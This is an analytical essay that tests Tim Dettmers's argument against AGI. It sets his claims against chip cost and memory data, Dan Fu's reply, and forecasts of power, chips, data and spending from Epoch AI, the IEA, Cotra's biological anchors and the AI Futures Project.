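A processor fetches numbers from memory and then combines them. Smaller transistors have made the combining extremely efficient, but they help less with the fetching, because the numbers still have to travel. Dettmers writes that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, a small memory inside the processor. Its three levels all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their contents are farther away. He says engineers could easily build a chip that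 did 10¹⁹ operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

He doesn't expect much help from new kinds of neural network either. The transformer combines nearby information in one type of layer and brings in distant information through another, called attention. He thinks this design is close to the best that physics allows.

His next premise is that "linear progress needs exponential resources". In particle physics, each new test of the theory costs far more than the last. Similarly, most new ideas in a mature field add little because they refine old ones. According to Dettmers, AI used to offset this because graphics chips improved exponentially, so roughly steady spending produced steady progress. Without better chips, spending has to grow exponentially to keep progress steady, and he expected that growth to last "maybe one, maybe two more years".

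Dettmers says graphics chips' performance per cost peaked around 2018. He argues that manufacturers have since relied on improvements that can be made only once: 16-bit numbers, circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster stacked memory, hardware for copying data, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. In his view, going below four bits would bring only trade-offs. Better ways of linking chips in a rack would still help, but he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

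The essay uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires machines to do economically useful work in the physical world. Dettmers complains that people in the Bay Area leave physical work out of their definitions. He then argues that general robots won't have much effect, because factories already use specialised machines, data about the physical world is expensive to collect, and many of the remaining jobs aren't worth automating, such as unloading his dishwasher, which takes him two minutes. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that physical tasks make up the largest sector of the economy. Nursing and construction, for example, are physical work worth a great deal of money. Someone could also accept everything he says about robots and still expect AI to do nearly all intellectual work.

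The bigger gap in the argument is that Dettmers doesn't say what human-level AI would require. Even if each step in ability takes ten times the resources of the last, human-level AI could be one step away or ten, and one or two more years of scaling might be enough.

He has a similar objection to superintelligence. A self-improving AI would face the same rising costs, so he expects it to fill gaps in what AI can do without setting off a runaway process. Rising costs make a runaway process harder, but whether they prevent one depends on how quickly a better AI makes research more productive, and he gives no figures for that.

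### The forum comments of 2020

Dettmers had been more specific in the LessWrong comment mentioned earlier, which he posted as tim_dettmers in about August 2020 in a thread of users' AI forecasts. He listed limits that he thought chips would reach within a couple of years: structures can't be smaller than atoms, a given area of chip can shed only so much heat, and signals can't travel faster than light. He also said that clusters had a maximum useful size, because doubling the number of chips sometimes doubled the training time.

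Dettmers considered two orders of magnitude realistic and allowed another one or two for neural networks that scale better, such as mixtures of experts, which use only part of the model for each token. Measured by training computation, most of the combined allowance is already gone, with a rise of 3.2 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025. The clusters also kept growing.

He thought only quantum computing could still lead to AGI, around 2035 to 2037, and expected AGI never to arrive if that failed. But this conclusion depended largely on his strict definition of AGI. Under the looser one, he largely agreed with Ethan Perez, another AI researcher, who gave a 25% chance that existing methods would reach AGI, most likely around 2029.

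A reader pointed out in the discussion under *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* that physical limits restrict how good a chip can be, not what it costs. Manufacturers could keep making the same chip more cheaply as they gained experience and built larger factories. The same objection applies to the 2025 essay, and its claim about cost is easy to check.

### What chips have cost since 2018

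NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, already had the first three of Dettmers's one-off features, so comparing later chips with it at 16 bits excludes most of the gains he discounts. Because NVIDIA doesn't publish prices for these chips, the table uses rough market prices: $10,000 for the V100, $12,500 for the A100, $30,000 for the H100 and $35,000 for the B200.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Per watt | Per $1,000 | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
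|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2017 | 125 | 0.4 | 13 | 0.9 |
| A100, 2020 | 312 | 0.8 | 25 | 1.6 |
| H100, 2022 | 989 | 1.4 | 33 | 3.4 |
| B200, 2024 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 64 | 8 |
| Rubin, 2026 | 4,000 | about 2 | – | 22 |

Performance per dollar and performance per watt both rose about fivefold in seven years. Even if the prices are wrong by a third, performance per dollar did not peak in 2018.

Dettmers may have got his date from ordinary graphics cards. At launch prices, NVIDIA's best gaming card of 2018 did fewer 32-bit operations per second per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. The RTX 4090 of 2022 did about three times as many as the 2017 card, but the RTX 5090 of 2025 only matched the 4090, at about 52 billion. So gaming cards did stall on this measure, but several years later than Dettmers said.

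The newest AI chips also partly support his argument. The B200 is two large chips joined together, and NVIDIA makes them with nearly the same process as the H100, so each half is only about 14% faster than an H100. Rubin does no more 16-bit operations per watt than the B200. Its designers focused on shorter numbers, and with 8-bit numbers it is about four times as fast as the B200 on roughly twice the power. The chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis also reports that the B300, an updated B200, does over 50% more 4-bit arithmetic.

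Training costs are another way to check whether computing has become cheaper. A dollar bought at least 13 times as much computation for Grok 4 as for GPT-3, though this factor is rough because the two cost estimates count different things. Bigger budgets contributed much more to the growth in training computation, a factor of about 120.

This undermines Dettmers's account of the past. Spending on the largest models was growing exponentially, at roughly 2.5-fold a year, while chips were still improving. If chips had stopped improving after GPT-3, the same budgets would still have bought about 120 times as much computation as GPT-3 used. A complete halt in hardware progress would considerably slow the growth of AI training, but it wouldn't be what started the exponential growth in costs.

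### The wait for memory

His premise about memory has held up better. In the time a V100 needs to fetch one 16-bit number, it can do about 280 operations. An H100 can do about 590. Rubin can do about 800 for each 8-bit number it fetches, so the operations per number fetched have nearly tripled since 2017. That is a serious nuisance for engineers, but much milder than memory inevitably falling hopelessly behind.

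SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that memory speed grows two to three times per generation, which fits the table. Latency, the delay before the first number arrives, hasn't improved at all. In one of the firm's examples, the B200's memory is fast enough to give a single user 3,047 tokens a second, but real systems are far slower because they lose time starting and coordinating many small programs, called kernels.

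Memory also explains why a chip that is writing text can look almost idle. To produce one token for one user, it fetches each number in the model and uses it for only two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A B200 could have done about 560 in that time, so it is using

2 / 560 ≈ 0.4%

of its arithmetic capacity. Serving 14 users at once raises this to 5%, and it takes about 280 to keep the chip fully busy. A mixture of experts needs many more. Kimi K2 sends each token to 8 of its 384 experts, so each expert sees one token in 48, and full use would take over 13,000 users at once. This calculation ignores the memory that each conversation takes up, which makes full use harder still.

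Dettmers concluded from this that better software for small installations could wipe out the advantage large companies get from having many customers, and make their expensive data centres a liability. He saw two other threats to those investments, new methods and a switch to other chips, such as Huawei's Ascend. The switch has at least begun. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis published analyses of DeepSeek's support for Ascend chips and of Amazon's Trainium as a training chip.

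### Fu's reply

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers within days in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and leads the work on kernels at Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' peak capacity, and that running models often uses less than 10%. Fu thought better software and training with 4-bit numbers could recover much of the rest.

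The 20% utilisation figure is right, at least for DeepSeek-V3. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.7 million chip-hours. At their peak speed for 8-bit numbers, the chips could have done 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so utilisation was 17%. Against the 16-bit peak, it would be 35%.

So the percentage depends on which peak one chooses, as Meta's results show. With Llama 3, Meta reported 40% utilisation, or about 400 trillion operations a second per chip, using 16-bit numbers. For the largest Llama 4 model, it used 8-bit numbers on the same kind of chip and reported 390 trillion. The chip's theoretical peak is twice as high with 8-bit numbers, so utilisation fell by half although the actual speed hardly changed. The newer model was a mixture of experts on twice as many chips, which makes it harder to keep the chips busy. Even so, some of Fu's unused capacity may exist only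 on the specification sheet, as Dettmers would expect.

The part that engineers can recover is also a one-off. Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% doubles the useful computation, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers could double it again. Training computation grows about fivefold a year, so a factor of four equals about ten months of growth. Fu is right that there is room for improvement, but using it would only postpone a hardware limit. The gains may be larger for running models, where 4-bit numbers are already common. Most of the setups that SemiAnalysis recorded when DeepSeek released its V4 model used 4-bit numbers for the experts and 8-bit numbers for attention.

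Fu's other main point was that the models of 2025 were trained on old hardware, and that clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest chips had not yet had any effect. This was in effect a prediction, and it soon came true. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained its Astra model on 100,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. DeepSeek had used 2,048 chips, each less than half as fast. Huang called Astra AGI, but he has an interest in saying so because his company sells the chips, and a model that does no physical work wouldn't meet Dettmers's definition.

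Progress didn't slow in the year after the essay. Dettmers had suggested on Twitter that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, but METR's time horizons grew several-fold between January and November 2026. His claim that the gains from scaling in 2025 were unimpressive holds up better. But models kept improving during the lull in training computation that Epoch AI noted, which counts against his conclusion.

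### What they agreed on in January

The two men discussed their essays on a podcast in January 2026. According to the host's outline in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck, 2026), they still disagreed about hardware. Dettmers stressed the overhead of moving data between memory and processor, while Fu stressed the performance that software was wasting. They agreed that AI's impact would depend on how widely people adopted it and how well they used it. Fu thought agents had already crossed a threshold because they could help write kernels, which he called the "final boss" of programming. He compared managing agents to managing interns, who need clear instructions and small tasks.

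Dettmers was just as enthusiastic about agents. In a post that month, *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, he wrote that they should produce more than 90% of code and text. He had used Claude Code for eight months, and thought it was a large part of why his first year as a professor had felt easy. He could draft a four-page grant proposal in an hour and a half. He also said that an AI model had written more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his spoken notes.

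This contradicts the essay less than it seems to, since the ideas were his and the essay expected AI to be useful everywhere. He also described failures, including a system for handling his email that he spent more than 100 hours on, then timed and found slower than Gmail. He thought people would always have to direct agents, because even agents that could do anything couldn't do everything at once on a limited number of chips.

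Dettmers's own research is some of the best evidence for Fu's side. In 2024 he tested a small open model on SWE-bench, which tests whether a program can fix real software bugs, and it solved almost none. The model kept misspelling the names of functions it tried to look up. Matching its attempts to the nearest real name raised the score to 7%, and closing the tags it left open raised it to 14%. Further fixes of this kind raised it to 24%, about level with GPT-4o at the time. These gains didn't require a better chip or even a better model. His team later trained a larger coding agent with just 32 graphics chips at first, though it learned from the output of a stronger model, which is easier than improving on the best existing models.

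### What falls due by the end of 2027

| Dettmers's claim in 2025 | When it can be judged | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per cost peaked around 2018 | Now | False for AI chips, which improved about fivefold from 2017 to 2024 |
| No meaningful gains remain after 4-bit numbers | Partly now | Rubin is about four times as fast as the B200 at 4 bits and reads memory nearly three times as fast |
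| Better racks run out in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Mixed |
| One or two more years of scaling remain | December 2026 to December 2027 | No sign of a stop in the first year |
| AGI, including physical work, will never happen | No date | Cheap general-purpose robots don't exist |

The evidence on racks is mixed because the big jump came before the essay. The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov compares how much fast memory the chips in one tightly linked system can share. Older NVIDIA servers had 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, and the Blackwell racks had 14 to 20. A Rubin rack has 20.7, hardly more than the last Blackwell rack, although its memory is much faster. Google's Ironwood system starts at 50 terabytes, which Nesov thought would allow models ten times as large as those of 2025. NVIDIA plans a successor, Rubin Ultra, for 2027, which will provide another test of the essay's claim.

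Dettmers's shorter deadline for scaling is days away, and the longer one is December 2027. Companies are still building data centres, and SemiAnalysis expects them to add 50 gigawatts in 2027 alone. If they finish those data centres and the much larger models trained there are barely better, Dettmers will have been right about scaling, even though he was wrong about 2018. If models keep improving at their 2026 pace, his prediction will have failed, and the claim that AGI will never happen will have lost its main support.

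## What forecasts based on power, chips, data and money say now

Dettmers expects scaling to stop soon. Whether it does depends partly on the supply of power, chips, text and money, which forecasters use to estimate how much computation AI developers will have. Some also predict what AI will be able to do with that computation. This is much harder because it also requires an estimate of R, the requirement, which can't be derived from counts of chips or gigawatts. Moravec's dates for intelligent machines, for example, were poor even though his later hardware forecasts were good.

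### Epoch AI's four limits

The most detailed forecast of supply is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published in August 2024. The computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year and had reached about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years at that rate would give

5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

That is 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used, a step about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Sevilla's team asked whether a shortage of power, chips or data, or delays inside the computers, would prevent a training run of that size.

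For power, the team started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, they needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. But the team expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these save a factor of 24, so the run needs

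27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 GW.

One site might not be able to supply that much power, but a company can split a training run between sites. The team assumed that American data-centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to about 90 in 2030, and that other uses would take 60 gigawatts of that. If the company with the most capacity had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80% of its share for one run, that run would have 8 gigawatts.

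For chips, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. The data limit comes from the amount of text, images and video on the internet.

Delays, or latency, limit training because data is handled in batches, and each batch has to wait for the one before. A model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of 60 million tokens, would need about 230 million batches. To finish in nine months, the computers would have to process each batch in a tenth of a second, however many chips they had.

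| Limit | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many American sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20–400 million H100s for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | At least 290–440 microseconds per layer of the network | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

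The most limiting input caps the size of a training run. Nobody knows which input that will be, so the team gave each one a range and treated some of them as correlated. For instance, a future with many chips was also likely to have plenty of power. The combined estimate was 2 × 10²⁹, exactly on trend. This is lower than the middle estimate for chips alone, 9 × 10²⁹, because in many of the possible futures another input runs short first. Power was the most likely to run short first, followed by chips.

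The computers for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The team didn't try to settle whether anyone would pay.

### Chips are ahead of schedule

The 2024 forecast was that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and each chip would get 44% faster a year, so the computing power sold would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page of findings up to November 2026, estimates that it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

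Sevilla's team calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's chips, the world would need about 100 million for such a run to be possible. It had more than 15 million around the end of 2025, and if that number grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in early 2028.

The developer's assumed share of chips now looks too high, though. The team's best guess was that one training run could use 26% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. According to its *Power demands of frontier AI training*, AI's power use is split about equally between training, experiments and serving customers. The three companies would therefore have had an average of about 2–3% of the world's computing power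 each for training. That share lowers the middle estimate for chips from 9 × 10²⁹ to about 10²⁹ FLOP. A company could exceed that estimate by taking chips off other work for a few months, but it would have to turn customers away.

Memory chips are in short supply, as the 2024 report predicted. In October 2025 the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said it had sold its entire output for 2026. In December its American rival Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers. So far the shortage has probably hurt people buying computers more than AI developers, because manufacturers have moved production from ordinary memory to the kind AI chips use.

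Training runs also seem close to the trend. OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 Blackwell chips. If they ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak for 100 days, which is a guess, they did about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Fourfold growth since August 2024 would have reached about 10²⁷ operations by now.

### Power, grids and local votes

Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current amount. That is an average power of 114 gigawatts. The IEA had earlier projected, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that demand would rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Growth from 485 to 1,000 in five years is about 15% a year, the rate Epoch AI had assumed for the United States.

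The 1,000 terawatt-hours is a forecast of how much electricity data centres will use, though people sometimes read it as a limit on AI. A six-gigawatt training run lasting 300 days would use about 43 terawatt-hours, or 4% of that total. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of the power needed for the largest runs in 2030 to 4–16 gigawatts. Runs of that size would use 3–12% of the total if they also lasted 300 days.

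The more immediate problem is getting power to particular places. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the IEA counted 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. That is roughly Britain's peak demand (Eastmoney, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than current peak demand there.

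According to Epoch AI, in the United States a new transmission line takes about ten years, a new power station waits around five years for a grid connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. A gas plant takes less than two years to build. This helps explain why some developers generate their own power, and why the IEA expects gas to supply around 60% of American data centres' electricity in 2030.

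Local votes can block a site even when power is available. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously not to annex the land for a large data centre, but the developer continued the project without the city. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Much of that total was only delayed, and a developer that loses one site can look for another. Opposition would limit AI as a whole only if it spread to nearly everywhere with spare power.

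None of this had slowed the growth of the largest sites by mid-2026. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Running out of text

If computation grows fourfold each year and developers keep increasing models and data in proportion, the data needed doubles each year. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web had 500 trillion. Growing from 15 trillion to 500 trillion takes about five doublings, so training would need all the text on the indexed web in 2029.

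In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they changed the forecast to between 2026 and 2032, because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to work well as training data and developers could usefully train models on the same text several times.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter may be too optimistic for current models. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens, or 480 per active parameter. At that ratio, a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the trend reaches in 2027, would use up 500 trillion tokens. Training on those tokens four times would allow 16 times as much computation, or 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

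The biggest change since 2024 is that models now generate much of their own training material, known as synthetic data. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it try many solutions and reward the ones that work. Sevilla's team estimated that generating enough good data to train a model ten times as large as the generator would take about as much computation as the training itself. If available computation grows fourfold a year, doubling the amount needed causes a six-month delay. The team left synthetic data out of its ceilings because the evidence was mixed.

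It is still unclear how far this method extends beyond mathematics and programming. *Slowdown After 2028* raises the possibility that the training mostly brings out abilities the model had learned from human text. If so, the supply of text still matters. METR's finding that models do best on checkable tasks fits this worry, though the models have been improving at judgment too.

### Who will pay

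Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) expected that to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) cites a Bank of America forecast that the world will spend $1 trillion on data centres in 2026 and $2.1 trillion by 2028. If both are annual figures, spending will grow by about 45% a year. If chips also keep improving as they have since 2017, the computing power bought each year will grow about 1.8-fold annually, slower than the current 2.5-fold.

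AI developers' own spending on computation is growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending from close to $40 billion a year to $640 billion, nearly as much as those five technology companies were due to spend in total in 2026.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the combined revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. As long as that growth continues, revenue can keep up with spending. But the same trend reaches $100 trillion a year at the end of 2031, which is close to the world's current annual output, so growth must slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy first.

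Developers are also committing money they have not yet earned. In November 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, and expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of that year. Investors have to cover the difference, and the IEA warns that data-centre growth will be sensitive to the returns they expect. If investors lost confidence, AI could slow long before it reached any physical limit.

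### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used forecasts of computing supply to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate the computation needed for training, whereas Moravec had compared computers with a working brain.

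The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, taken as 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is 10²⁴ operations. The highest anchor, about 10⁴¹ operations, is an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since neurons evolved. A third is based on the amount of information in the human genome.

Cotra gave most weight to three estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size, which have the form

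training computation = F × H × D.

F is the computation the network does per second of experience, D is the number of examples it needs, and H is the number of seconds before it gets feedback on its performance. With round values of 10¹⁶ for F and 10¹⁵ for D, the product of the three is 10³¹ FLOP if feedback takes one second and 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP if it takes a year, as it might for someone running a company. The three estimates use different values of H.

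Cotra put 65% of the probability on the three neural-network estimates and most of the rest on the other anchors. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, that better methods would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that a developer would spend $1 billion on one run in 2025 and eventually 1% of American GDP. Her median date was about 2050.

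Two years later Cotra moved the median to about 2040. In a published discussion in 2023, Cotra gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

The spending assumption was good, since Grok 4's training cost about $490 million in 2025. Methods improved much faster than Cotra assumed. If the computation required halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of four in five years, but Ho and colleagues estimate a halving every 8.4 months for language models, which gives a factor of about 140. The lifetime anchor was too low, at least for current methods, because Grok 4's training used 500 times as much computation and Grok 4 still could not do most people's jobs.

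### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described the multiple-stage fallacy, answered Cotra in 2021 with the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He objected to using the brain to estimate any arrival date for human-level AI. He accepted that it might arrive soon, and suspected that 2050 was too late an estimate.

Yudkowsky's simplest example uses power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use power too differently for the comparison to be useful. He thought the same was true of comparing operations. The number of operations a task takes depends on the method, so a forecaster would have to know when people will discover better methods, and measurements of neurons can't reveal that. He pointed to Moravec as an earlier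 forecaster who had made the same mistake.

Cotra had tried to allow for better methods by assuming a steady rate of improvement. Yudkowsky doubted that a smooth curve could account for inventions like the transformer. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year.

The bounds have held, but they are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so this is a weak test. The median forecast moved by ten years in two years, and no new measurement of the brain caused the change, which supports Yudkowsky's argument.

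### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, no longer bases its dates on the brain. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the methods. To estimate how much effective compute such an automated coder needs, the group extrapolated from METR's time horizons, from revenue, and from how much AI speeds up programmers.

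The last method has a simple version that works like the formula for the wait at the start. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain has to go from 1 to 19, so

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. Chips and gigawatts don't appear in the sum.

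The November update shortened the dates mainly because of a new estimate from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

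They then used several extrapolations to estimate when an AI could replace the best human researchers. Projecting AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) gave July or September 2027. Projecting the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and using its employees' reports of how much faster they worked gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to scenarios that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

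This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of the evidence concerns one company and some of it is people's impressions of their own productivity. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times, whereas a METR study published in February measured 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution is only about 1.2.

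The forecast depends indirectly on computation, because the full model includes it and the trends come from years when it was growing fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) expected slower growth in training computation to hold back progress, before accounting for AI's help with research. Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the disagreement about whether software could improve explosively without more chips. The need for more chips matters less over a single year, because many of those that developers will use in 2027 are already running or on order.

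### Will progress slow after 2028?

The strongest case for a slowdown is about growth rates and doesn't require any resource to run out completely. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, about when natural text runs out. Scaling that took six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. If AI has not reached crucial abilities before growth slows, it might need decades more. An essay in the magazine *Nautilus* also names energy and data as the limits on AI.

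Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect slower growth even if money and power remain available. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, but sites that need more than a gigawatt usually take years. Meta's Hyperion was due in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Suppose a company waits to see how well one data centre pays before building another ten times as large. Its computing power grows 3.2-fold a year if each centre takes two years, but 1.8-fold if each takes four.

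Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* examined investment, data, hardware and energy, and judged that all four could keep growing to the end of the decade. It considered the most credible reasons for a slowdown to be a change of mood among investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

A power shortage also wouldn't stop progress outright. If the power available for training stopped growing tomorrow, chips would still do about 1.28 times as much computation per watt each year. If methods also kept improving 2.7-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold, which is about half the current pace in orders of magnitude. Growth could be slower still, since better methods may themselves depend on more computation, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

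Each of these forecasts assumes that something will stay the same, and each could turn out wrong in a way that people can observe.

| Forecast | What it holds fixed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024: runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030 | Power supply grows no faster than utilities and analysts expect; one run gets 10–40% of the chips | Developers with the money can't find the power or chips for even 10²⁸ FLOP by 2029 |
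| IEA, 2026: 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 | Investors keep paying for data centres | Use in 2028 is far from 750 terawatt-hours |
| Epoch AI, 2024: web text runs out in about five years | The ratio of text to model size | Models far beyond 10²⁹ FLOP keep improving on human text alone |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | No new source of general training data | Training computation still grows fourfold a year in 2030 |
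| *Nautilus*: energy and data limit AI | The energy and data that a given ability takes | AI keeps gaining new abilities while its use of both levels off |
| Cotra, 2020: median of about 2050 | A steady rate of improvement in methods | Transformative AI arrives this decade, or is still absent long after runs pass the highest anchor |
| AI Futures Project, 2026: AI replaces the best researchers in 2027 | Recent acceleration continues, with no deliberate slowdown | Leading companies still need their human researchers in 2028 |

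The last forecast and *Slowdown After 2028* can both be right. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a chip shortage in 2029 would come too late to prevent it. If AI falls just short of that before the shortage, the remaining steps could take a very long time. The August forecasts covered both possibilities. Eli Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.
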